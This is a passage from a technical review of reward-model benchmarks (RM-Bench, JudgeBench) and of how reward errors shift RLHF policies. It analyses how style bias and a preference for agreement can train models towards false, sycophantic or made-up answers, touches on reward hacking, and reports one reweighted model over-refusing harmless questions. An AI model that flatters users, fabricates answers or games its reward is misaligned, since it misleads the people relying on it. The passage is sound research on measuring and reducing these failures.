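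The DPO models scored 6 to 22 points higher than the ordinary reward models at matched style on all four data sets. This advantage depends on the starting model. When Liu and colleagues left that model out of the implied scores, the DPO models fell behind the ordinary reward models on average across all of RM-Bench.

RM-Bench also scored a chat model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, in this way, and it had the highest matched-style accuracy on Chat, at 82.7%. It was more accurate when the wrong answer had the better presentation (80.3%) than when the correct answer did (72.9%), so it slightly favours the plainer answer. An implied score adds up one term for every token, and each term can be negative, so a long answer can score lower just because it is long. SOLAR came only 14th overall because it did poorly on mathematics and code.

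### Errors in mathematics and code

The errors in RM-Bench's Math and Code items are ones GPT-4o made while trying to solve the problems. Liu and colleagues had it answer each problem several times, with some randomness, and used known answers or automatic tests to pick one correct and one incorrect attempt. The 529 Math items and 228 Code items all use the same three styles.

One Code item asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect attempt uses Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14. The detailed version of this attempt states that `round` rounds halves away from zero. GPT-4o made this false statement without being instructed to, and the code looks sensible unless the reader knows how `round` treats halves or runs the program.

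Reward models were much worse at detecting these errors. When the two answers had matched styles, 33 of the 36 models scored between 50% and 70% on Math. On Code, all 36 scored between 48% and 61%, with Nemotron highest at 60.5%. The detection claim is close to true here, at least for reward models from 2024. When the incorrect answer had the better presentation, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.4% on Math and 30.7% on Code.

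The naturalness of the errors is probably not the only cause. A reward model scores an answer after one reading and cannot work through the algebra or run the code. Factual errors in Chat can contradict facts the model has already learned, which makes them easier to detect in one reading.

Style bias can also depend on the subject. On Math, InternLM2-20B-reward scored 67.4% when style favored the false answer and 64.9% when it favored the true one, so style made little difference. On Chat, the same model scored 23.7% when style favored the false answer and 92.4% when it favored the true one.

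### Scores since 2024

Most later papers report Easy, Normal and Hard scores for all of RM-Bench, averaging Chat, Math, Code and Safety equally, which can be misleading. Liu and colleagues emphasise that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got only 46.6% on Hard overall, just below chance. But the model was far from chance in all four domains, scoring about 34% on Chat, 28% on Math, 31% on Code and 93% on Safety, where one answer refuses the request and the other doesn't.

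The highest published scores since then belong to a later Skywork series. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million. People and language models labeled about a million pairs together, and the human annotators had to use a search engine when a choice depended on facts. Language models and a reward model labeled the rest. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet still used this series as the top of their comparison.

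| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

On these numbers, the best reward model has almost closed the style gap. Its average of 93.5% on Hard means that it scored at least 74% in Chat, even if it scored 100% in the other three subjects.

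That model's score calls for caution because Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B may have trained on benchmark items, a possibility Land and Bikel's audit had raised. RM-Bench's items were public before the Skywork team released its models, and the team drew its pairs from more than 40 public sources. The version trained on all 40 million pairs also scored seven points higher on Hard than the version trained on the selected 26 million. Adding back only bad pairs should not have helped, so the discarded pairs may have been useful, or some may have resembled the test.

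The Qwen3-8B model is probably a more reliable guide to what better data can achieve. It used the same training pairs and is about the same size, and its 70.1% on Hard beats all but two of the 36 models in the 2024 tests by more than ten points. Those two, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (69.4%) and the DPO model trained on HH-RLHF (69.6%), scored only 67.6% and 63.0% on Normal, against 85.7% for the Qwen3-8B model. The Qwen3-8B model still scores 22 points lower on Hard than on Easy.

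Ordinary reward models have improved less. Sun and colleagues tested six based on Llama 3.1 8B, including two that Malik and colleagues trained for RewardBench 2. The six scored 73% to 76% on Normal and 34% to 54% on Hard. Published scores for the same model can differ between papers, which limits comparisons over time. For example, InternLM2-20B-reward scored 50.7% on Hard in the 2024 tests and 62.8% in the Skywork team's tests.

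LLM judges haven't clearly solved the problem either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report overall averages of 73.1% for GPT-4o and 74.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and 83.9% for RM-R1, a judge that reasons before it chooses. These averages combine the three style conditions, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from style.

### Removing the style cue

Two experiments from 2026 tried to remove the cue from existing reward models or training data. They also provide the best evidence that recognising errors and favouring style are partly separate.

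Sun and colleagues edited reward models without retraining them. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. To find the features that responded to Markdown, they compared 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They then set the ten strongest features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across the six models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, while Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. The models lost some of their preference for Markdown but kept almost all of their ability to recognise the better answer.

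Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training pairs instead. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 preference pairs would change its losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. They then chose weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, reversed the labels of the 5.3% of pairs whose weights came out negative, and trained again.

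| Chat accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| New weights | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |

In the bell-curve model, the weight of style falls from 0.92 to about zero, while the weight of the error barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.65. Yet Easy and Hard are both about eight points below Normal. Style differences no longer favour one side on average, but they may still raise or lower individual scores, which would make the error harder to detect.

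The new weights came from RM-Bench's own items, so these results don't measure accuracy on unseen questions. The average on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. In Safety, Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, because the reward model now preferred a short refusal to a full answer too often. Hard accuracy on Code stayed at 29%.

The two experiments differ on which style cue matters most. The new weights mostly penalised length. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet compared pairs of similar length, the weights were almost unrelated to headings or lists. Sun and colleagues changed only the Markdown and still got a large effect. Length and Markdown probably both matter, in proportions that depend on the reward model and its training data.

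Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may respond to cues other than length and Markdown. They noticed one reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues added a few polite phrases to the rejected answers, and the 2024 Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

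## JudgeBench Knowledge: exam answers that the writing model itself gets wrong half the time

GPT-4o wrote the false Chat answers in RM-Bench by adding errors on purpose. The 154 Knowledge pairs in JudgeBench contain errors that GPT-4o made while trying to answer exam questions correctly, so they are closer to the mistakes a policy makes during RLHF. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested preferred the correct answer 56% to 63% of the time, and guessing gets 50%. The common summary that reward models do little better than chance on facts is accurate for these pairs. But GPT-4o gets the underlying questions right only about half the time, and the pairs are scored more strictly for LLM judges than for reward models.

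### From an exam question to a pair

MMLU-Pro is a public set of 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 randomly chosen questions from each discipline. They mention 7,000 answers, which works out to five per question. The prompt asked GPT-4o to think step by step and then write the letter of its choice five times, such as "KKKKK".

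A program then compared the letter with the exam key. GPT-4o-mini, which also had the key, checked each answer separately, and the team discarded the roughly 2% of answers on which the two checks disagreed. One question asked which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right. GPT-4o chose the correct muscle but wrote "IIIIi", so the program found no valid answer. Without the second check, a correct answer like this could have been used as the incorrect one in a pair.

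Of the 1,400 questions, 347 had at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The team randomly chose 11 pairs per discipline, 154 in total.

One model wrote both answers in each pair, so style is little help in telling which is correct. Across all of JudgeBench, which also covers reasoning, mathematics and code, the correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561. The labels are also better grounded than those in RewardBench 2, because they come from an exam key rather than the opinions of two language models.

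An exam key only shows whether the final choice is correct, though. An explanation can include a false statement and still reach the right answer, or be accurate except for one mistake that leads to the wrong answer. "Knowledge" is also a loose name for the category, since physics and chemistry questions often require calculation as well as facts.

### Questions at the edge of GPT-4o's knowledge

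Suppose GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that five attempts include both a correct and an incorrect answer is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is 94% when $p$ is 50%, 41% when $p$ is 90%, and 5% when $p$ is 99%. The procedure keeps nearly every question that GPT-4o gets right about half the time, and few that it almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Tan and colleagues intended this, because they expected a model that can't answer a question consistently to have trouble telling its own right and wrong answers apart. When they had GPT-4o solve the 154 selected questions, it got 48.7% right.

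The other three quarters of the exam questions produced no pairs, because a pair needs one true and one false answer and GPT-4o got these questions either right every time or wrong every time. JudgeBench therefore leaves out the questions GPT-4o answers most reliably and its most consistent errors, some of which may come from common misconceptions.

A score of 60% on these pairs is some evidence of how well a reward model judges answers to prompts that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A reward model also has the best opportunity to teach the policy the correct answer on those prompts. The score doesn't mean that the reward model picks the false answer 40% of the time in ordinary training, because many RLHF prompts aren't exam questions, and on many others the policy's answers will mostly be right.

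The selection also puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage when it acts as the judge. Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on all the GPT-4o pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o also scored lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs are probably harder in general, but that difference is too small to explain all of Claude's 20-point drop. A reward model built from the same language model as the policy may have a similar disadvantage, because it would start with the same gaps in its knowledge.

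### What 154 pairs can show

| Reward model | Correct out of 154 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 97 | 63.0% | 55–70% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 96 | 62.3% | 54–70% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92 | 59.7% | 52–67% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 59.1% | 51–67% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87 | 56.5% | 49–64% |

Random guessing would get 87 or more pairs right about 6% of the time, so the lowest score is not significantly above chance at the usual 5% level. The other four are probably above chance, but not by much.

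The order of the models means very little. GRM-Gemma-2B, built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, gets five more questions right than a reward model with 27 billion parameters. Larger language models usually learn more facts, so either the ranking is noise or these reward models make little use of the facts their underlying models have learned.

Tan and colleagues checked whether 154 pairs were enough by expanding the Knowledge set to 770. Six LLM judges ranked in the same order on both sets, but individual scores moved by up to about four points. GPT-4o fell from 50.6% to 46.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 35.1% to 39.4%. They didn't report reward models on the larger set. The margin of error there would be about 3.5 points, less than half that of the smaller set, so a reward model scoring 56.5% would be clearly above chance.

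### Two verdicts for a judge, one score for a reward model

An LLM judge gets credit if it chooses the correct answer in both orders, or if it chooses correctly in one order and declares a tie in the other. Two ties count as a failure.

A judge's chance level therefore depends on how often it contradicts itself. If its verdicts are unrelated to correctness and it contradicts itself on a fraction $i$ of the pairs, its expected score is $(1-i)/2$. That is 25% for a judge that picks at random each time, 0% for one that always picks the first answer, and 50% for one that consistently picks, say, the longer answer. Ties lower the score further. PandaLM, an older judge, scored 9.1% on Knowledge, largely because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts across JudgeBench.

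Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the random baseline for judges and conclude that reward models generally outperform them. Their own figures allow a fairer comparison for two judges that never declared ties. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53.4% across all 350 pairs and contradicted itself on 18.9% of them. Each contradiction contains one correct verdict, so

$$\text{accuracy per verdict} = 53.4\% + \frac{18.9\%}{2} = 62.9\%$$

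Skywork's reward model of the same size scored 62.3%, so its apparent nine-point advantage disappears. The same calculation raises the score of Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge from 57.4% to 66.6%, above every reward model in the comparison.

Tan and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o's verdicts contradicted each other. If that rate were also about a fifth, GPT-4o's 50.6% on Knowledge would correspond to about 60% per verdict, level with the reward models. Such a rate is plausible, since *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that changing the order of the answers changed the choice 21.9% of the time for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter judge, and 0.2% of the time for a reward model.

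Later papers use several scoring rules. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports the share of correct verdicts among those that a program could read, and separately reports "stable accuracy", which requires a correct verdict in both answer orders. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) appears to count each of 700 verdicts separately, so guessing would score 50%, but it lists the results in the same column as the two-order scores from 2024. Its 8-billion-parameter model seems to beat GPT-4o on Knowledge by more than 11 points, but most or all of that lead could come from the different scoring rule.

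### Solving a question and judging its answers

Tan and colleagues compared judging with solving for four models, and on Knowledge the results were often close. Judging ought to be easier, since the judge has only two candidates and can check the reasoning in each.

To interpret these scores, suppose a language model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. With ten options, its score as a solver is $S = k + (1-k)/10$. If it guesses separately in each order as a judge, its score is $J = k + (1-k)/4$. GPT-4o's 48.7% as a solver gives $k = 43\%$, which predicts a score of 57% as a judge.

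| Model | Solving | Judging | Judging, as predicted from solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0% | 62.3% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 50.6% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 55.8% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | 49.4% | 44% |

The predictions are off by one to seven points, which is within the sampling error of such a small test. On Knowledge, seeing two worked answers therefore seems to help a model little beyond narrowing its guesses. This is partly because the judging prompt told each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. GPT-4o may also fall short of its prediction because it was inclined to give the same false answers itself.

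Mathematics shows a different pattern. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the Mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% and judged 64.3% correctly. A worked solution contains steps that a judge can check even if it couldn't have found them itself. With a false statement about anatomy or law, the judge may have only its memory to check against.

A guess at a single verdict is right half the time, so the formula becomes $k + (1-k)/2$. A reward model would score 60% on average if it picked the right answer reliably in a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

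### Missing facts and missing thought

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The extra thinking should remove errors on Knowledge that come from hasty judgement, but it should help much less with errors that come from missing facts. JudgeBench's Reasoning category, whose 98 pairs include logic puzzles, provides a comparison because the question in a logic puzzle contains most of what a judge needs.

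| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | Both orders |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | Both orders |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3% | 86.7% | Both orders |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | Both orders |
| F/S-RM 8B, immediate verdict | 62.6% | 58.6% | Single verdicts |
| F/S-RM 8B, after reasoning | 61.9% | 77.6% | Single verdicts |
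| F/S-RM 4B, immediate verdict | 63.6% | 66.8% | Single verdicts |
| F/S-RM 4B, after reasoning | 58.0% | 77.0% | Single verdicts |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at high effort, beat GPT-4o by 17 points on Knowledge and 36 on Reasoning. The models also differ in other ways, and GPT-4o was judging its own answers. Comparing o3-mini only with itself, at different effort levels, is a cleaner test. At high effort, it got seven more of the 154 Knowledge pairs right than at low effort, and 20 more of the 98 Reasoning pairs.

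The F/S-RM rows come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, which trained judges that can either give a verdict immediately or reason first. Reasoning added 19 points to the 8-billion-parameter judge's score on the Reasoning pairs but none on Knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored worse on Knowledge after reasoning. These results suggest that small judges mostly lack the facts, and that longer reasoning doesn't supply them.

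Other results suggest that careless judging also plays a part. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained pairs of judges from the same language model and the same human preference data. One judge in each pair earned reward only for choosing the answer that people chose, and the other also had to give reasons that matched theirs. Requiring good reasons raised Knowledge accuracy from 55.8% to 66.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 65.6% to 73.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Matching people's reasons is unlikely to teach a judge much anatomy or law, so the judges rewarded only for their choices were probably failing to use facts they already had. During that training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

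Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 65.6% overall on the 350 pairs without thinking and 84.0% with it. Even if it judged 90% of the pairs outside Knowledge correctly after thinking, its Knowledge score would still have been about 76%. That is well above the F/S-RM judges' scores, so thinking probably helped this model on Knowledge too, perhaps on the questions that need a calculation.

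The same experiments tested what happens when a small model doesn't need to know the answer. Subramanian studied 14 "decision models", which choose between options in one pass without writing text. Kev-4B, the weakest, scored 66.6% when it compared two answers. Its score rose to 88.0% when GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each question and Kev-4B only had to decide whether each candidate agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models scored above 90% this way. On Knowledge pairs, this is close to matching answer letters, so the test can't show whether a model was missing a fact or a calculation. It does show that these models could compare answers well once they had the right one.

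### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Judges that reason now do far better than any judge from 2024. Subramanian reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6 on all 350 pairs, both with reasoning. There are no separate Knowledge scores alongside these, but the overall scores imply a minimum. Opus 5.5 got about 19 pairs wrong, so even if all of them were Knowledge pairs, it would have scored 88% there. The same calculation gives a minimum of 84% for GPT-5.6. Part of the improvement may come from exposure to the test, whose questions and answers have been public since 2024.

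*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a Knowledge score of 90.9% for GRAM-R², the highest among the smaller specialised judges. GRAM-R²'s developers trained it on more than a million preference and reasoning examples, some from StackExchange. Other recent judges in the comparison score much lower, including Principles-Qwen32B at 74.6% and RewardAnything-8B at 61.0%.

Overall averages in that comparison are unreliable because it copies many figures from other papers that averaged differently. It lists 82.0% for its own best judge, counting every pair equally, and 81.0% for GRAM-R², averaging the four category scores. GRAM-R² leads by 84.9% to 82.0% if every pair counts equally, but trails by 81.0% to 85.1% if every category does. Knowledge makes up 44% of the pairs but is only one of the four categories, so the choice of average matters most for a judge that is unusually good or bad at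 facts.

Reward models that output a score have improved less, at least among those with available Knowledge results. The two diffusion reward models that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, which produce a distribution of scores for each answer, reached 55.8% and 54.9%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 308 pairs, combining the GPT-4o and Claude versions. The margin of error would then be between five and six points, so both results are close to chance. Both models use a frozen encoder from an older reward model, which may limit how many facts they can draw on.

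The newer Skywork V2 reward models are stronger, but their published JudgeBench scores combine all four categories. Wang and colleagues list 73.4% for the Qwen3-8B version. Nandakishore measured 76.4% for an 8-billion-parameter version on 70% of the JudgeBench items, compared with 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 92.3% on RM-Bench.

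## How errors in the reward change what a policy writes

Knowing that a reward model picks the true answer on 60% of the JudgeBench Knowledge pairs isn't enough to predict how its errors will change a policy. The effect of training also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the two answers and how often the policy already writes each one.

### From a score gap to a change in odds

The policy $\pi$ maximises its average reward minus the KL penalty. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the policy's own answers, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, so both terms fit under one logarithm:

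$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

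The policy can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) treats this result as well known and applies it to rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

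For a false answer $f$ and a true answer $t$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(f \mid x)}{\pi^*(t \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(f \mid x)}{\pi_0(t \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,f) - r(x,t))/\beta}$$

In the Schrödinger's cat example, the true answer scored 0.01 above its false copy and 0.18 below the longer false answer. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used in their PPO experiments, the first gap multiplies the odds of the true answer against the false copy by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, and the second multiplies the odds of the longer false answer against the true one by $e^{3.6}$, or about 37.

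Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.18 means only a 54% preference for the longer false answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that with $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy reproduces the reward model's preference probabilities, so it would write the false answer 54% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it would do so 97% of the time, because dividing the gap by 0.05 raises the labellers' odds to the 20th power.

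### How far to trust the number 37

The figure of 37 combines one reward model's scores with a $\beta$ that Malik and colleagues used for other models, and reward scales are arbitrary. Doubling every score would leave all the accuracies unchanged but raise 37 to about 1,340. Malik and colleagues warn that reward models can have very different score ranges, so they compared ranks rather than raw scores when they studied which answers different models favour. They also repeated some PPO runs with $\beta = 0.0325$, a value that would raise 37 to about 250.

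Developers sometimes also reset $\pi_0$ to the current policy partway through training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the problem $k$ times with these resets has the same optimum as solving it once with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In its experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but resetting gave significantly better answers as measured by the true reward. The formula therefore predicts the reward model's score better than it predicts answer quality.

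Real training also stops short of the optimum. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that developers commonly run only a few passes over the prompts. They prove that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement grows tenfold when the variance of those scores falls a thousandfold. A score gap of 0.01 may therefore barely change the policy before training ends. An answer that the policy almost never samples also has little chance to become more likely, whatever its score.

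### A long answer can also be true

The calculation above compares a long false answer with a short true one, but the policy might also write a long true one. The closing clause raised the false cat answer's score by 0.19. If it raised the true answer's score by the same amount, the long true answer would score 4.67, which is 0.01 more than the long false one.

The table shows two invented starting policies, both of which write a false answer 20% of the time. Policy A never writes the long true answer, and policy B writes it 20% of the time. The "after" columns show the optimum for $\beta = 0.05$.

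| Answer | Score | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, true | 4.48 | 80% | 29% | 60% | 5% |
| Long, true | 4.67 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 78% |
| Short, false | 4.47 | 15% | 4% | 15% | 1% |
| Long, false | 4.66 | 5% | 66% | 5% | 16% |
| **All false answers** | | **20%** | **71%** | **20%** | **17%** |

The same reward model makes policy A much less truthful and policy B slightly more truthful. A quarter of policy B's true answers and a quarter of its false ones are long, so the preference for length makes the answers longer without favouring the false ones.

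More generally, suppose an error lowers the score by $a$ and an elaborate style raises it by $b$. Let $q_f$ be the share of the policy's false answers that have the elaborate style, and $q_t$ the share of its true answers that do. At the optimum, the odds of a false answer against a true one change by a factor of

$$e^{-a/\beta} \times \frac{1 - q_f + q_f\,e^{b/\beta}}{1 - q_t + q_t\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

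As the style bias grows, the fraction approaches $q_f/q_t$. If 30% of the false answers and 20% of the true ones are elaborate, the style bias can multiply the odds of a false answer by at most 1.5. Policy A has no such limit, because none of its true answers are long.

The style-opposed accuracies in RM-Bench show that many reward models have a large $b$. We also need $q_f$ and $q_t$ for a real policy, and RM-Bench can't be used to estimate them because Liu and colleagues constructed every combination of style and truth themselves. JudgeBench gives some indication, since GPT-4o's correct and incorrect answers in it are equally long on average. On questions like those, a preference for length would have little effect on truthfulness.

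Open-ended questions could be different, because a longer answer contains more claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has at least one error about 10% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 33% of the time. A reward model that favours length would then also favour answers with errors, even if it lowered the score a little for each error it found.

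### Random errors and systematic bias

A reward model can score near 50% on pairs of true and false answers because its errors are unrelated to truth. It then scores the false answer higher on about half of the prompts and lower on the rest. Averaged over many prompts, RLHF doesn't shift the log-odds of the false answer over the true one in either direction, so it doesn't steadily push the policy towards falsehood.

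Random errors can still make a policy write more false answers. Suppose a policy writes one false answer 20% of the time and one true answer 80% of the time, and the reward model favours one or the other at random by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the false answer's share rises to 65% on half of the prompts and falls to 3% on the other half, for an average of 34%. The average rises because a policy that is mostly right has more room to get worse than to improve. The damage is smaller if each wording of an answer has its own random error, because the errors then largely cancel within a prompt.

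A reward bias that points the same way on most prompts doesn't average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about the people who label the data. If stress changes raters' choices at random, the changes average out over many labels, but a persistent shift in one direction survives any number of labels and enters the reward model. Their claim about stress is a hypothesis, but the statistical point applies equally to a shared taste for long answers. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar result for the training step, where averaging over more sampled answers makes the policy's updates less noisy but doesn't remove a bias in the reward.

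Malik and colleagues' PPO runs give a crude illustration of the difference between random and systematic errors in a reward model. Training with a reward model that scored 21.9% on RewardBench 2, near chance, barely changed the policy's average score on nine tasks (54.2 against 54.1), while training with one that scored 6.1% lowered it to 38.0. The team had produced these poor reward models by reversing labels in their training data, so the second was systematically wrong about nearly everything. Style bias is a narrower error, and it affects truthfulness only where the preferred style is correlated with false answers.

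When a user states a false belief, any answer that agrees with it is false, so a preference for agreement is a preference for falsehood. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested for this preference by adding a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

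The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so an average over all prompts could hide their failures on the rest. The instructions to agree or to correct may also have produced answers unlike those the policy would write without them.

### Best-of-N uses only the ranking

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.18. The number of samples, N, plays the role of $1/\beta$. As N grows, the result depends increasingly on the answers the reward model ranks highest.

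For policy A in the table, the long false answer wins whenever it appears among the samples. False answers win 20% of the time with one sample, 19% with four, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The small dip at four samples comes from the short false answers, which lose to any true answer. For policy B, the long true answer wins whenever it appears, so false answers win only 9% of the time with four samples and 2% with 16. The lead of 0.01 reduces false answers much more here than in KL-penalised training, where policy B still wrote them 17% of the time.

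Shapira and colleagues tested whether selection shifts answers in the predicted direction on their prompts. Selecting from more samples made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake where the reward models had favoured agreement on average, and less likely where they had favoured correction. The experiment involved no training, so it supports the account of selection more directly than the account of PPO.

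### What pair accuracy leaves out

A reward model can score the true answer higher in most pairs and still make the policy write more false answers. Suppose that every true answer to a prompt scores 0.1, that 90% of the false answers score 0, and that the other 10% score 0.3. The true answer then wins 90% of the pairs, and false answers have the lower average score. But with $\beta = 0.05$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 41 for the false answers and 7.4 for the true ones, so the odds of a false answer rise by a factor of 5.6. With $\beta = 1$, they fall slightly. Shapira and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a few false answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger.

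A reward model can also have perfect accuracy and still train a policy poorly. Pair accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher, so Razin and colleagues could shrink the score gaps of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing its accuracy. The policy then improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models. For best-of-N sampling, however, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

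The policy's own error rate is missing too. Let $p$ be the share of false answers that the policy writes before training, and let $m_f$ and $m_t$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its false and its true answers. In this notation, Shapira and colleagues' result for the change in that share is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_f - m_t)}{Z(x)}$$

If the reward doubles the odds of a false answer, an error rate of 50% rises to 67%, while one of 1% rises to 2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its knowledge is effectively safe from this drift. That holds for modest reward gaps, but a gap that multiplied the odds by 37 would raise a 1% error rate to 27%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the policy is wrong half the time, which is roughly GPT-4o's error rate on the JudgeBench Knowledge questions.

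The benchmark's answers may also differ from those the policy writes. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models, using a stronger reward model in place of human judgement to decide which answers were better. One trained only on other models' answers scored 76.2% on pairs of such answers and 58.7% on pairs sampled from the policy. One trained only on the policy's answers scored 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. Choosing between these two by their scores on other models' answers would have selected the worse one for judging this policy.

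### None of the tests includes "I don't know"

When a policy rarely writes the true answer to a question, training mostly shifts probability between confident false answers and abstentions. Suppose the policy abstains 30% of the time and makes up an answer 70% of the time, and the reward model scores the made-up answer 0.1 higher than the abstention. By the same odds formula, with $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy makes up an answer about 95% of the time. A reward model could have this effect even if it ranked the true answer above the false one in every pair of confident answers.

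None of the three tests appears to measure that gap. In RM-Bench Chat, the false answer is a copy of the true one with an error inserted, so both make a definite claim. RewardBench 2 Factuality sorts answers into accurate and inaccurate, with no category for abstentions. GPT-4o might have labelled an occasional "I don't know" as accurate, since it contains no false statement, but the procedure isn't designed to produce such items. JudgeBench pairs an answer that matches the exam key with one that doesn't, so an abstention could appear only as the rejected answer, compared with a correct one.

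RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 include refusals in their Safety items, but most of these items test whether the reward model prefers refusing a harmful request to complying with it. Malik and colleagues left underspecified questions out of RewardBench 2's Safety items, though the honest reply to such a question may be that it can't be answered as asked.

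## Do better benchmark scores give better trained models?

Pair accuracy leaves out so much that a reward model with a higher benchmark score could, in theory, train a worse policy. Several teams have tested this by using many reward models on the same policy and comparing the results with the benchmark scores. The scores predict best-of-N results well, but in reinforcement learning they mainly separate very bad reward models from the rest. The published results are also averages over many skills, and factual knowledge is at most a small part of them.

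### Choosing among 16 answers

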